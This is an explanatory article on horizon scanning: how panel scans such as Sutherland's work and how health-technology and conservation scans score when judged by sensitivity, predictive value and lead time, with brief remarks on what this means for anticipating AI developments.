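# Does Structured Horizon Scanning Catch AI Surprises That Expert Attention Misses?

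## What is horizon scanning, and how does a scan work?

Horizon scanning is a systematic, repeated search of many sources for early signs of important developments, with set steps for filtering and ranking them. Governments, health services, conservation bodies and military planners use it to learn of new technologies and threats while there is still time to prepare. The searchers may be civil servants who read journals and news feeds, or a panel of specialists who send in suggestions and vote on them. A scan usually produces a short list of perhaps fifteen or twenty developments, with a paragraph or a page on each, for people who decide policy or research funding.

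The alternative to a scan is expert attention, which is what specialists notice and pass on in their ordinary work, without a scanning duty or procedure. For example, a virologist reads an odd case report and rings a colleague, or an AI researcher sees a result that nobody expected for another five years and tells people about it. No one organises this and it costs nothing extra, so a scan is worthwhile only if it finds developments that the specialists would have missed, or finds them sooner. After someone notices a sign, people still have to judge it correctly and act on it, and an organisation can do well at one of these three steps while failing at the others.

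People use the term "horizon scanning" loosely, which matters when comparing results. *Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on anticipating biological invasions, objects that many studies in that field confuse horizon scanning with gathering near-term information, and that a survey of experts' hot topics is not itself a scan. In health care, *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (Garcia Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues, 2026) accepts "pipeline analysis" as another name for a scan and includes technologies close to market entry. A health scan may therefore score well by identifying drugs that were already in trials, which are far easier to spot than a capability that no laboratory has yet shown.

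### Weak signals

A scan looks for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous pieces of evidence that a significant change may be under way. The idea comes from corporate strategy. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) starts from the observation that most of the firms caught unaware by the 1970s oil crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems. Commentators had blamed the lack of such systems when earlier shocks surprised companies.

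Ansoff's answer was to act earlier, on worse information. Mankelwicz and Kitahara describe his five-level scale of knowledge in *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals*. At level one, a manager has only a sense of threat or opportunity. At level two, the manager knows where the change is coming from, and at level three, roughly what it will do, how much and when. Level four adds some knowledge of the possible responses, and at level five the manager can project the outcome. A weak signal is evidence at level one or two. For example, a bank that suspects AI will change fraud somehow is at level one, and a bank that knows the source is cloned voices is at level two. A bank that can estimate next year's calls and losses is at level three, so its evidence is no longer a weak signal. On Mankelwicz and Kitahara's reading, Ansoff thought managers could see weak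 signals but searched too little and too late once they had them.

Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, point out that the concept of a weak signal originally lacked an accurate definition, and that later writers supplied far too many. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, reviewed 152 papers and found 68 separate descriptions. They broke these into keywords, grouped the keywords statistically and arrived at a definition in which a signal's weakness is its distance from the perceiver's frame of reference. Their example is Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who watched a video of the iPhone's launch in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. He did not know about the subscription model that would bring it to so many people. The evidence he saw was clear, but it was far from what he knew about selling phones.

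If that is right, a signal's strength varies with the reader. The same technical paper can be routine to one person and unintelligible to another, so whether a scan finds something "new" depends on who is on the panel.

Scans also face a timing problem that no choice of panel removes. Amanatidou, Butter and colleagues described it in their 2012 paper *On concepts and methods in horizon scanning*, based on their work on a European Union scanning project. An early signal has little evidence behind it, so policy-makers doubt or ignore it. They listen once the evidence has built up, but by then the signal is no longer novel and it may be too late to prevent harm.

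### Searching for the unlisted, watching the listed

Amanatidou and colleagues also distinguished between exploratory scanning, which means searching for issues that nobody has yet listed, and issue-centred scanning, which means watching for further evidence on issues already listed. The field still uses this distinction. They compare the first to generating hypotheses and the second to testing them.

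In an exploratory scan, the scanner starts with little more than a policy field, such as energy, and very general search terms, such as "breakthrough", "crisis" and "promising". The scanner searches blogs, conference papers, social media and reports, and compiles a long list of observations. Experts then select and group those that seem plausible, new to policy and potentially large in effect. An issue-centred scan starts with a document that already tells most of a story, such as an article arguing that a discovery will lead to an upheaval unless governments act. The scanner identifies some events that should happen if the story is true, then watches for them. Intelligence analysts would call these indicators, which are observable events, chosen in advance, whose occurrence raises the probability of a specified threat.

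The European project tried several tools for both. A wiki for collecting contributions failed because experts would send links but not write articles. Text-mining software picked out phrases that occurred often, which Amanatidou and colleagues call a fundamental flaw because whatever occurs often is already fairly well known. Software has changed a great deal since 2012, but part of the problem is more about language. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes that a really novel issue may not yet have any keywords to search for.

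An exploratory search takes more work than issue-centred watching and returns more irrelevant material, but only an exploratory search can find developments that are not already on the list. Many organisations do both, exploring occasionally to add to the list and watching the listed issues in between.

### One scan, from scope to report

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues developed a panel procedure for exploratory scanning. Conservationists have used it every year since 2009, and other fields have copied it. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017) applied it to the engineering of living things in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, which describes the procedure in enough detail to follow an issue from suggestion to publication.

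The organisers first limited the scan to emerging issues, up to about 20 years ahead, that could affect society worldwide and were little known outside biological engineering. They also had to decide how broad an issue should be. A topic like "regulation of bioengineering" tends to score well because it contains dozens of smaller issues, but it is already widely known and too broad to base a decision on. So the organisers sent round one example written at five levels of breadth, from dual-use research (research that can both benefit and harm people) down to a single symposium about one kind of dual-use experiment. They asked for issues at about the middle level, such as changes in the rules for that kind of experiment.

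The 27 participants, who came from universities, industry, security and policy, then asked around among colleagues, and each submitted short summaries of two to five issues. Merging duplicates left 70 issues. All the participants worked in Britain or the United States, a limit that Wintle and colleagues acknowledge. Such limits are hard to avoid. *Aligning Horizon Scanning Approaches with Differing Needs and Topics*, a 2026 paper on chemicals and pollution, warns that organisers who find experts by looking up the lead authors of papers will miss co-authors from poorer countries. The conservation panel consults more widely. *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, reports that 26 participants consulted an estimated 700 people for the latest list, though only a little over a tenth of them lived outside Europe, North America, Australia,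 New Zealand and Japan.

Next, every participant in the bioengineering scan privately scored all 70 issues from 1 to 1,000 for "suitability", a blend of plausibility, novelty and potential impact, and noted which issues they had heard of before. People use such scales very differently, so the organisers converted each score into a Z score:

Z = (score − that person's average score) ÷ that person's standard deviation

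The standard deviation measures how widely a person's scores spread. If someone averages 700 with a standard deviation of 50, a score of 800 is a Z score of +2. For someone who averages 500 with a standard deviation of 200, a score of 900 is also a Z score of +2. The organisers averaged the Z scores for each issue and ranked the issues by the result.

Issues that scored low in this ranking dropped out unless participants asked to keep them for discussion. Participants kept two this way, and the organisers later added one more. Thirty-four issues went forward.

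For the assessment, each participant investigated three or four of the surviving issues, so that every issue had two or three investigators. Most investigators were neither experts on the issue nor the person who had proposed it. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024) explain in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* that outsiders should have fewer preconceptions, and that the experts in the room will contribute what they know anyway. The group met in Cambridge in November 2016, discussed all 34 issues and scored them again in private. Scoring anonymously, discussing the issues and then scoring again resembles the Delphi method, in which a panel scores anonymously over several rounds and gets feedback between them. This is meant to let people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior.

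The 20 top-ranked issues made the list, with two late changes. The group merged two issues because it judged one to be an example of the other, which made room for the issue ranked 21st. It also voted to replace brain–machine interfaces because it did not consider them really biological engineering. The report appeared a year after the workshop, with the issues grouped by whether they were most relevant within five years, in five to ten years, or later.

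A scan can take much longer than a year to publish. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025) used a closely related procedure to examine the military use of AI to enhance human performance. Thirty-three participants cut 62 issues to 12, and the investigators were called "cynics". Brain–computer interfaces, which were out of scope in the bioengineering scan, appear more than once on the list. The workshop took place in June 2022 and the paper came out in December 2025, a delay of three and a half years, which is very long in this field. Participants may have told colleagues about the issues sooner, but other readers had to wait for the published list.

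Scan reports often give less detail than these papers do. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues checked 17 reports from Britain's national centre for scanning health technologies, where they work. Only 46% described how the scanners had selected items, and 38% gave the search strategy.

### Where a surprise drops out

When someone on the panel spots a real surprise, the scan can most easily lose it at the first cut, when the long list is reduced to a short one. At that point nobody has investigated the development, and its proposer cannot argue for it. The other participants score it from a short summary, in a batch of dozens, partly on plausibility. Most of them will find it implausible if it is far from what they know, which is also what makes it a surprise.

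Averaging makes this worse. Suppose 4 of 27 participants understand an issue and give it a Z score of +2, while the other 23 are unimpressed and give it −0.4. The average is −0.04, about the middle of the field, and since roughly half the issues go forward, this one may or may not be among them. An issue that all 27 find mildly interesting, at +0.3, goes forward easily. The conservation panel now picks its final 15 by median rank, and a keen minority has even less effect on a median than on an average.

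Ilmola and Kuusi (2006), in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight*, treat the opposite pattern, a low average score with wide disagreement, as a potential weak signal because it suggests that a few people have seen something the rest have not. They tried this in an international energy company, where 130 managers and senior experts contributed 342 observations about the business environment. Randomly formed groups then worked on the unusual observations in different ways. People who wrote scenarios separately online included an average of 8.7 issues in each, and about 40% of the ideas were radical. A group that met in a single workshop produced six descriptions, one of them radical. Another group, after two rounds of workshops, had four descriptions, all on the same theme, because it had deleted the parts that did not fit.

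This suggests that discussion, which a panel needs to filter out nonsense, also filters out unusual ideas. But the evidence comes from one company, the groups had slightly different tasks, and a radical idea is not necessarily correct.

Ilmola and Kuusi explain such losses with three filters that Ansoff described. The surveillance filter is the method of looking, which determines what data come in. The mentality filter is the set of beliefs people use to judge what makes sense. The power filter consists of managers who delay or neglect news that would reduce their importance. In the Sutherland procedure, the choice of participants and their reading acts as the surveillance filter, and the first scoring acts as the mentality filter. Anonymity weakens the power filter inside the panel, but not in the ministry that receives the report.

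The rescue rule is a sensible safeguard for the first cut, since one determined participant can keep an issue in the scan. Participants use it sparingly, and in the 2026 conservation scan they kept only one issue that way. Issues are also lost before the long list exists, because each participant reads for months and then submits at most five, and nobody records the ones they left out.

### Four kinds of surprise

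"Surprise" covers several different failures, and scanning could help with only some of them.

A scan has little to offer when nobody has imagined a development, since no participant can write a summary of it. It may still help if parts of the development appeared in separate sources. Amanatidou and colleagues say that scanning has a "creative function" as well as an alerting one, because people who compare many signals may put together an issue that no single source contained. That is possible, though it is hard to see how anyone would measure how often it happens.

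*People imagined it but thought it remote.* The oil embargo roughly fits this category. According to van Veen and Ortt, it surprised even the experts who had foreseen that oil prices would rise. Scanners call sudden events with low probability and high impact "wild cards". Scanning should in principle help most here, because the idea is already in circulation and someone can list it, choose indicators and raise its estimated probability as evidence comes in. In practice, the emphasis on plausibility tends to keep such events out of scans. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues found no wild cards in their 17 reports, and explain that the readers of those reports wanted plausible innovations they could act on soon.

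*Only insiders knew.* This can happen simply because professions have little contact with each other. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues recall that in 2012 very few conservation practitioners had even heard of synthetic biology, although it was already a busy field. A panel that mixes professions is a good way to fill such gaps, and this is perhaps its best use. Deliberate secrecy is harder to overcome. An AI company knows things about an unreleased model that no search of public sources will reveal, and Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland list commercially and politically sensitive material among the things that online scanning cannot reach. An insider on the panel may know the secret but not be free to submit it. Some work is hidden even within organisations. Ilmola and Kuusi describe a "bootlegging" phase in new technologies, when a few enthusiasts carry on without their managers' full knowledge.

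*Someone warned and nobody acted.* In this case the signal had already been found, so more searching would not have helped. Participants in the European project's workshops rated some issues as very important in every respect, but the policy-makers present doubted that anyone would take them further, because the issues did not fit the current policy agenda. A scan might make a warning harder to ignore by attaching a group's name and a date to it, or it might equally produce another report that nobody acts on.

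We can reasonably hope, then, that scanning will reduce "remote" surprises and those that come from obscurity. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues describe roughly the same scope when they say that scanning deals with "unknown knowns" and "known unknowns". This leaves a large gap for AI, because much of what matters happens inside a few companies.

### Keeping score

Judging a scan requires a few measures that doctors use for diagnostic tests. In a hypothetical example, a panel considers 200 developments and flags 30. Ten years later, judges decide which of the 200 turned out to be important.

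| | Proved important | Proved unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of examined developments that proved important, 20 of 200, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of important developments that the panel flagged, 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of unimportant developments that the panel did not flag, 162 of 180, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged developments that proved important, 12 of 30, or 40%.

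Of these measures, a reader of the report experiences only the positive predictive value, which depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose the same panel, with the same sensitivity and specificity, reviews 2,000 developments of which only 20 will matter. It still catches 12, but it also flags 10% of the other 1,980. That makes 198 false alarms, and the positive predictive value falls to about 6%. Important surprises are rare almost by definition, so even a good scan will mostly list developments that come to nothing, and a busy official may understandably stop reading.

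The panel procedure deals with this by fixing the length of the list, which also limits sensitivity. If 40 important developments are coming and the list has room for 15, sensitivity cannot exceed 37.5%, however good the panel's judgment is.

Lead time is the interval between a warning and either the event or the moment others noticed the issue. These two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a panel flags a development in March 2020, specialists start to discuss it in January 2021, and it happens in March 2024. The panel was four years ahead of the event, but the scan added only the ten months by which the panel preceded the specialists.

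Most scans leave too few records for this arithmetic. Calculating specificity requires records of the rejected items as well as the chosen ones, and the health reports that Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues checked scored 9% for listing excluded technologies with reasons. But Hereth and colleagues published their anonymised score sheets for the whole long list, and the organisers of an Antarctic science scan put about 1,000 submitted questions online, including those that did not make the final 80.

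### What would count as a fair test

A fair test of a scan needs a list of important developments that people drew up independently of it. Scorers who start from the scan's own list learn something about its positive predictive value but nothing about what the panel missed. They will also be tempted to score generously, because they can count almost any later event as fulfilling a broad issue. This is one more reason to care how broadly issues are defined at the start.

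The warnings need dates and wording specific enough for a stranger to judge whether they came true. Time bands such as "five to ten years" help only a little. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues acknowledge that the "relevance" by which they sorted issues into bands is a subjective and fuzzy measure. A warning should count from the date when its intended users could have read it.

The requirement that scans most often fail to meet is a comparison group of experts who did not scan. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues mention that a conservation scan in 2013 flagged gene editing as a way to control invasive species and disease-carrying insects, and that work on both then took off. They do not credit the scan with this. It is hard to tell whether the scan even gave earlier warning than expert attention did without knowing what geneticists outside the panels were already telling people in 2013. The same problem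 arises with AI. The conservation panel presented the rise of artificial superintelligence as an issue in 2016, and Sutherland and colleagues now report that it has developed rapidly. The panel's warning may have been useful news for conservationists, but AI researchers had been arguing about the possibility for decades.

The comparison is hard to set up because the scanners are experts too, and they fill their long lists by asking other experts. In the cleanest design, the organisers would randomly assign half of a pool of specialists to scan, ask the other half at the same date what they expected, and score both sets of answers against the same independent list. Suppose that in the invented example above, the non-scanners had named 10 of the 20 important developments, including 9 that the panel had also flagged. The panel flagged 12 (60% sensitivity), so it would have caught only three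 developments that the non-scanners missed, and it would have missed one that they caught.

Accuracy matters even if scanning aims to improve preparedness instead, as Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) says it does. Nobody prepares for a development that the list left out, and preparing for the wrong ones uses up money and patience. Preparedness can also be tested by checking whether organisations that received the list got ready sooner than similar ones that did not. A stronger objection to scoring accuracy, which the same article raises in passing, is that some of the dangers scanners warn about are averted. International agreements, for example, have partly averted the unregulated fishing that scanners feared in the central Arctic. A scorer who asks only whether the fishing happened will count a sound warning as a false alarm, so the judges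 have to decide whether the danger was real when the panel gave the warning, preferably without knowing which warnings came from a scan.

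## How much do scans catch when their results are scored?

Most scored scans come from health care. Drug forecasts are well suited to scoring because drugs leave dated records. A company registers its trials and applies for a licence, then a health service decides whether to pay, and an evaluator can compare those dates with what the scanners wrote a few years earlier. Few organisations have made this comparison. When the American research body ECRI Institute (2015) announced a review of its own forecasts, it said this was why nobody could say how reliable such forecasts are.

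The fullest record is from England's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which gave the National Health Service advance notice of new drugs and other technologies. Two evaluations, eight years apart, put its sensitivity at 71% and 92%. They measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Judging and noticing

Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, evaluated the centre as if it were a diagnostic test. They compared its predictions of which technologies would have a large impact with what experts thought of each technology's impact three to five years later.

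| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 92–99% |

Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged technologies that proved unimportant. It means little when important technologies are rare, even though it looks like the best result in the table. If 6% of technologies matter, a scan that flagged nothing would have a negative predictive value of 94%.

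The percentages and intervals fit a sample of about 118 technologies, of which seven turned out to matter. If that reconstruction is right, the centre flagged five of the seven, plus 30 that came to little. Its 71% sensitivity is a rough estimate, because one more catch would have raised it to 86% and one fewer would have cut it to 57%. The centre still did better than chance, since picking 35 of the 118 at random would have caught about two of the seven.

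Simpson and colleagues caution that expert opinion is an imperfect standard and that a warning may reduce the impact it predicts, because the system is meant to help the health service control how a technology spreads. The table also excludes technologies the centre had never heard of, since it could not make predictions about them. The study therefore tests the centre's judgment but provides very little evidence about what the centre failed to notice.

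Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, instead started from lists of drugs that others had considered important and looked for an earlier report from the centre. The centre's sensitivity was 92% for drugs appraised by NICE, the body that appraises treatments for the health service in England, and 89% for drugs in a database kept by the centre's international collaborators. NICE went on to appraise 39% of the topics the centre had reported.

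Packer and colleagues also report a "false positive rate" of 60%, meaning the share of the centre's reports that nobody took up, which is roughly one minus the positive predictive value. In diagnostic testing, the phrase usually means one minus specificity, the share of unimportant things that the test wrongly flags. The two measures can differ widely: in the 2004 evaluation, one minus specificity was 27%, while 86% of the flagged technologies proved unimportant. The 60% is comparable to the 86%, so the share of wasted reports fell. Comparing it with the 27% would wrongly suggest that the centre had become much worse at rejecting unimportant technologies. Even the fall from 86% to 60% may not be an improvement, because the 60% depends on whether NICE appraised a drug and the 86% on whether experts called its impact large.

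### Testing the 92%

NICE had appraised 291 topics, and the centre had issued no earlier report on 44 of them. Packer and colleagues counted 21 of the 44 as misses and excluded the other 23 because they fell outside the centre's remit. By that count, the centre caught 247 of 268 topics, or 92%. If all 44 count as misses, it caught 247 of 291, or 85%.

Both are defensible, but the lower one seems closer to what a health service would want to know, because a drug can still come as a surprise even if spotting it was somebody else's job. The evaluators who decided on the exclusions worked for the centre, and two of them, Packer and Stevens, had also helped to write the 2004 evaluation. It would be better for an outsider to make such decisions, even if there is no reason to suspect bad faith.

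The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) had a slightly better arrangement. Its *Supporting Statement Part A* sets out a plan for a separate firm, Mathematica Policy Research, to assess the accuracy and completeness of the agency's scanning reports.

A more serious problem is that NICE's list was not independent of the centre's. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, explain that the centre's work informed NICE's choice of topics. Drugs the centre reported were therefore more likely to reach NICE's agenda, and drugs everyone overlooked could be missing from both lists. This raises the measured sensitivity by an unknown amount. The problem is smaller for the 89% from the international database, but it remains because scanning agencies share their findings. When Denmark tried out a national system, its organisers took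 about 200 technologies from information supplied by EuroScan, the agencies' international network, according to *The future should not take us by surprise* (2004).

The task may also have been fairly easy, because drug companies tell scanners what they are developing and many of the products are existing medicines. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) describes UK PharmaScan, a database in which companies enter their own coming products, as the primary source for all of Britain's national scanning organisations. Among the single-drug topics in the study that had reached published NICE guidance, 85% involved a medicine already licensed for another use.

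The 92% is good evidence that a funded office can keep track of an industry that reports to it, but weak evidence about whether scans catch surprises in a field like AI, where scanners have no such register.

### What counts as a hit

The same scan can look excellent or poor depending on which later event the evaluator chooses. Khan and colleagues at the Innovation Observatory, which now does England's health scanning, followed the 693 topics it sent to NICE between April 2017 and October 2021. NICE prioritised 94% of them, but by November 2021 it had published guidance on 70 (10%). Another 137 (about 20%) had been suspended or had ended early.

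Neither the 94% nor the 10% is quite a fair measure of the scanners' success. NICE's early approval shows mainly that the scanners understood what NICE wanted, and most of the topics without guidance were still in progress. Counting only the topics with a settled outcome gives 70 out of 207, or 34%, but that is probably too low because a company can abandon a drug faster than NICE can finish an appraisal. Most of the abandoned topics ended because the company withdrew its licence application or chose not to send NICE any evidence, after the scanners had filed their report. Khan and colleagues call such decisions "wild cards", and an outside scanner could probably have done little about them.

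The study also has no count of misses, because it starts from what the scanners submitted.

Spain's scanners, who look for technologies other than drugs, checked whether the technologies they identified later received a full assessment from the country's health technology agencies. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 technologies identified between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of those from the main sources, 31% later had a full assessment, and the scanners had identified all of these three years beforehand. That lead time is useful for planning, but it is measured against the assessment, and surgeons or laboratory staff may have known about the same devices just as early. The scanners found nearly a quarter of their technologies in PubMed, the standard index of medical papers, and a fifth came from industry, so other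 people already knew about these technologies.

*PD156 Scanning The Right Horizons* (Ng, Ju and colleagues, 2025) compared Singapore's scan with a Canadian agency's list of top trends. The scanners had identified 1,703 technologies, and 14 of the 20 they assessed in depth belonged to fields on the list. This overlap is reassuring if the Canadian list was right, which the comparison does not test. The fields were also broad. Five of the 14 matches fell under AI for diagnostics, which would cover a great many products.

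ECRI Institute checked its forecasts from 2007 to 2010 on four technologies against its own updates from 2013 and 2014, according to the trade magazine 24x7. The technologies included robot-assisted surgery and heart valve replacement through a catheter. Fifteen of the 20 early predictions held up, and the five errors all concerned two of the technologies. The reviewers concluded that forecasters should revise often, which seems sensible. All four were major technologies that ECRI had already found, so the 75% success rate reflects how well it understood them but doesn't show whether it overlooked others.

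### Doctors judging without a scan

None of these evaluations has a comparison group of experts who did not scan. The closest substitute is a small Danish study, *Selecting new health technologies for evaluation* (Douw and Vondeling, 2007). Douw and Vondeling asked six expert oncologists in 2000 whether each of 19 new cancer drugs would affect Danish health care over the next five years, then checked the answers in 2005.

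The oncologists' sensitivity was 63%, with an interval of 31–86%. Their specificity and positive predictive value were both 100%, so every drug they expected to matter did. These figures are consistent with the oncologists picking five of eight important drugs and none of the 11 unimportant ones.

The data do not support the conclusion that the scan did better, even narrowly, when 63% is compared with the English centre's 71%. These figures are five out of eight and five out of seven, and their intervals overlap almost completely.

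The studies also set different tasks. The researchers gave the oncologists a list of drugs, so this did not test whether doctors in ordinary practice would have heard of them. The oncologists worked within their own specialty, while the English centre covered technologies across medicine. About 42% of the Danish drugs proved important, compared with about 6% of the English technologies, and a positive prediction is much more likely to be correct when nearly half the candidates prove important.

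The perfect record is based on five drugs, and the lower end of its interval is 57%. For specificity, the lower end is 74%. Doctors with 63% sensitivity and 74% specificity, assessing the English mix of technologies, would have a positive predictive value of about 13%, slightly below the centre's. If their specificity were 100%, they would have no false alarms whatever the mix. We can't tell from the study which specificity is closer to the truth.

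Douw and Vondeling conclude that clinical experts can predict which drugs are unlikely to have an impact, but that health services should not rely on them to select the drugs that need evaluation. The second claim is well supported, but the first is more doubtful. The oncologists' negative predictions were less reliable than their positive ones, with a negative predictive value of 79%. Three of the 14 drugs they dismissed turned out to matter, and these are the errors that concern someone trying to avoid surprises.

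Scanners and specialists seem to judge a technology about equally well once they know about it, though the numbers are too small to be sure. If scanning has an advantage, it is probably in bringing the technology to someone's attention in the first place, which the Danish study did not test.

### What rarity does to a good scan

The English figures are enough to work out how common important technologies were, because the four quantities are linked:

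positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The centre flags 71% of the technologies that matter, correctly leaves 73% of the others unflagged, and is right in 14% of its warnings. Together, these figures imply that about 5.8% of the technologies matter, or 58 in every 1,000. The centre would flag 41 of those 58, along with about 254 of the 942 that do not matter. Of the 295 warnings its readers would receive, roughly one in seven concerns a technology that matters.

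If the base rate fell to 1%, only ten of the 1,000 technologies would be important. With the same scanners, the centre would catch seven of them and raise about 267 false alarms, so the positive predictive value would fall to about 2.6%. A reader would have to go through almost 40 warnings to find a correct one.

A flag from the centre multiplies the odds that a technology matters by about 2.6, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity (71 ÷ 27). That is useful when the odds are already fair, but it raises odds of 1 to 99 only to about 1 to 38. People scanning AI research for surprises would probably face lower base rates than the health scanners did, since a drug usually reaches a health scanner only after a company has spent years choosing and testing it.

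The usual remedy is to have specialists filter what the scan has flagged. The Danish pilot did something similar: clinicians in six specialties sorted 62 technologies with a new screening instrument and judged nine (15%) potentially important. This leaves much less to read, but the filter would have missed any of the other 53 that later proved important.

A rough calculation can compare two ways of combining a scan with clinicians' judgment. It uses the English base rate and gives the clinicians the oncologists' sensitivity of 63% and an assumed specificity of 90%. In the first, the clinicians review only the technologies the scan has flagged and keep those they agree with. In the second, they review all 1,000, and the health service acts on any technology that either the scan or the clinicians picked.

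| Per 1,000 technologies | Warnings | Important ones caught, of 58 | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan alone | 295 | 41 | 254 | 14% |
| Scan and clinicians agree | 51 | 26 | 25 | about 50% |
| Either one flags it | 375 | 52 | 323 | 14% |

Requiring both sources to agree removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, and half of the remaining warnings are useful. But it also misses 15 of the 41 important technologies that the scan had found, which lowers sensitivity from 71% to 45%. Accepting a flag from either source raises sensitivity to 89% and hardly changes the share of warnings that are useful, but the clinicians have to look at everything and the readers get 80 more reports.

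These figures assume that the scan and the clinicians make mistakes independently, but they probably do not. A technology that looks dull to a scanner is likely to look dull to a doctor too. If so, the second filter would lose fewer good items than the table suggests, and the "either" rule would gain fewer. Doctors might also overrate the same trivia that scanners did, so the filter would remove less of it.

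Which rule is better depends on how much harm a miss would do. Compared with the scan alone, requiring agreement spares readers 244 reports but misses an additional 15 important technologies, or about 16 fewer reports for each additional miss. That may be a fair trade for a drug that would moderately strain a hospital budget, but it looks like a bad one if the missed item could do serious and lasting harm. A scan meant to catch dangerous surprises should therefore be slower to add filters than one meant to plan spending, even though its readers will get more false alarms.

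### Getting the date right

A health service also needs to know when a drug will arrive. The English centre aimed to report new drugs about 20 months before launch, and new uses of existing drugs about 15 months before. It relied heavily on the companies for launch dates.

Doos and colleagues checked those dates for 123 drugs that received a European licence between 2009 and 2013. They counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within a month of the true date. Companies' predictions were accurate for 44% of licence applications and 24% of licences. Of the 80 drugs with both predictions, nine had both right. A company largely controls when it applies but has to wait for the regulator's decision, which would explain why companies predicted applications better.

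According to the counts in the paper's full text, 17 of the 63 predictions that companies made in the last two years before licensing were accurate (27%), compared with 9 of the 45 earlier ones (20%). The paper's summary gives the accuracy for those last two years as almost two-thirds, but that figure is the share of all 26 accurate predictions that were made in that period. Waiting until the last two years therefore helped much less than the summary suggests.

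Most of the errors were optimistic. Of 45 predictions made more than two years ahead, 30 named too early a date, and new drugs licensed later than predicted were about ten months late on average. Predicting too early is safer for planning than predicting too late, because the health service has more time than it expected, but it still wastes effort. Khan and colleagues found that NICE sent 27 topics back to the scanners for further monitoring, most often because they had arrived too soon.

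The accuracy figures may be too high, because the study included only drugs that were eventually licensed and so left out predicted dates for drugs that failed. The companies were also well-informed insiders forecasting a regulated process, with trials already under way, so the time bands in a panel's report are likely to be even less accurate.

### Lists with no record of their misses

Scanning agencies have not put much weight on finding out what they missed. Murphy, Packer and colleagues (2007), in *Effective early warning systems for new and emerging health technologies*, asked the 13 members of EuroScan what makes a system effective. The five main characteristics in their answers concerned relevance, independence, resources, defined customers and a clear route to decision-makers. Accuracy was not among them, although the members' definition of an effective system begins with identifying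 innovations likely to have a significant impact.

Nearly 20 years later, *Evaluating international collaboration on horizon scanning for pharmaceuticals* (Leeneman, Blommestein and colleagues, 2026) developed nine performance indicators for the International Horizon Scanning Initiative, a group of nine European countries that scan for new drugs together. Eighteen participants at a meeting of the initiative's executive committee ranked the indicators. "Accuracy of identifying disruptive pharmaceuticals", which is in effect the positive predictive value, came first with 111 points. "Accuracy of identifying non-disruptive pharmaceuticals" came last with 36. Measuring it requires going back to the drugs that the experts scored low and checking whether any proved disruptive, so it is the indicator that would expose misses of judgment.

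The initiative has not yet decided when to make either check. Britain and Canada already use performance indicators for their health scans, but Leeneman and colleagues report that the indicators are confidential.

The annual conservation scans, whose panel procedure Sutherland developed, have an even thinner record of misses. The organisers, Sutherland and Ockendon, put the total annual budget at £9,000 in *Conservation issues on the horizon* and say they often spend less. The English health centre cost about £1.8 million a year, 200 times as much. The conservation budget understates the full cost, because it can hardly cover the working time of everyone involved. The scan for 2014 had 20 core participants and at least 369 contributors. The health centre also had more to do, since it had to follow individual drugs and keep in touch with their makers, while the conservation panel publishes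 15 short items a year. Still, at £600 per item, a scan does not need to catch much to be worthwhile.

The first of these scans came about because conservationists had overlooked biofuels. In 2006 President Bush announced a biofuels programme in his State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar measures. Conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental costs. Sutherland and Ockendon recall thinking that they could have seen the issue coming if they had been looking.

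*Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) used scientific papers and the news to follow up the 15 topics from the first scan, ten years after it was done. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had low effects, and three had not emerged. If moderate effects count as a success, the scan succeeded on 11 of 15 topics, or 73%, which looks far better than the English centre's 14%.

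The two figures are not comparable, though. The organisers scored their own list, partly by how much attention each topic had received. Attention to environmental topics may well have grown overall in those ten years, so some of the 15 topics would have gained attention whichever ones the panel had picked. The scan could also have helped produce the attention, since a published list prompts papers and news stories, and this can make a weak prediction look like a success.

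A list like this can be useful even if its accuracy is unknown. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) reports that American regulators working on a food safety law learned partly from the 2012 scan that sterile farming, which the law might encourage, could harm wildlife. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a personal communication, but a result like this would justify spending several times £9,000.

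The published list alone cannot show whether the panel chose well, because that requires a comparison with the issues it rejected. For 2014, the participants submitted 81 issues, discussed 43 and published 15, leaving 66 rejected. If judges who did not know which issues had been published found that about 70% of the published ones and 20% of the rejected ones had come to matter, the panel would have chosen better than chance. If the two shares were about the same, it would have done no better than picking 15 issues at random.

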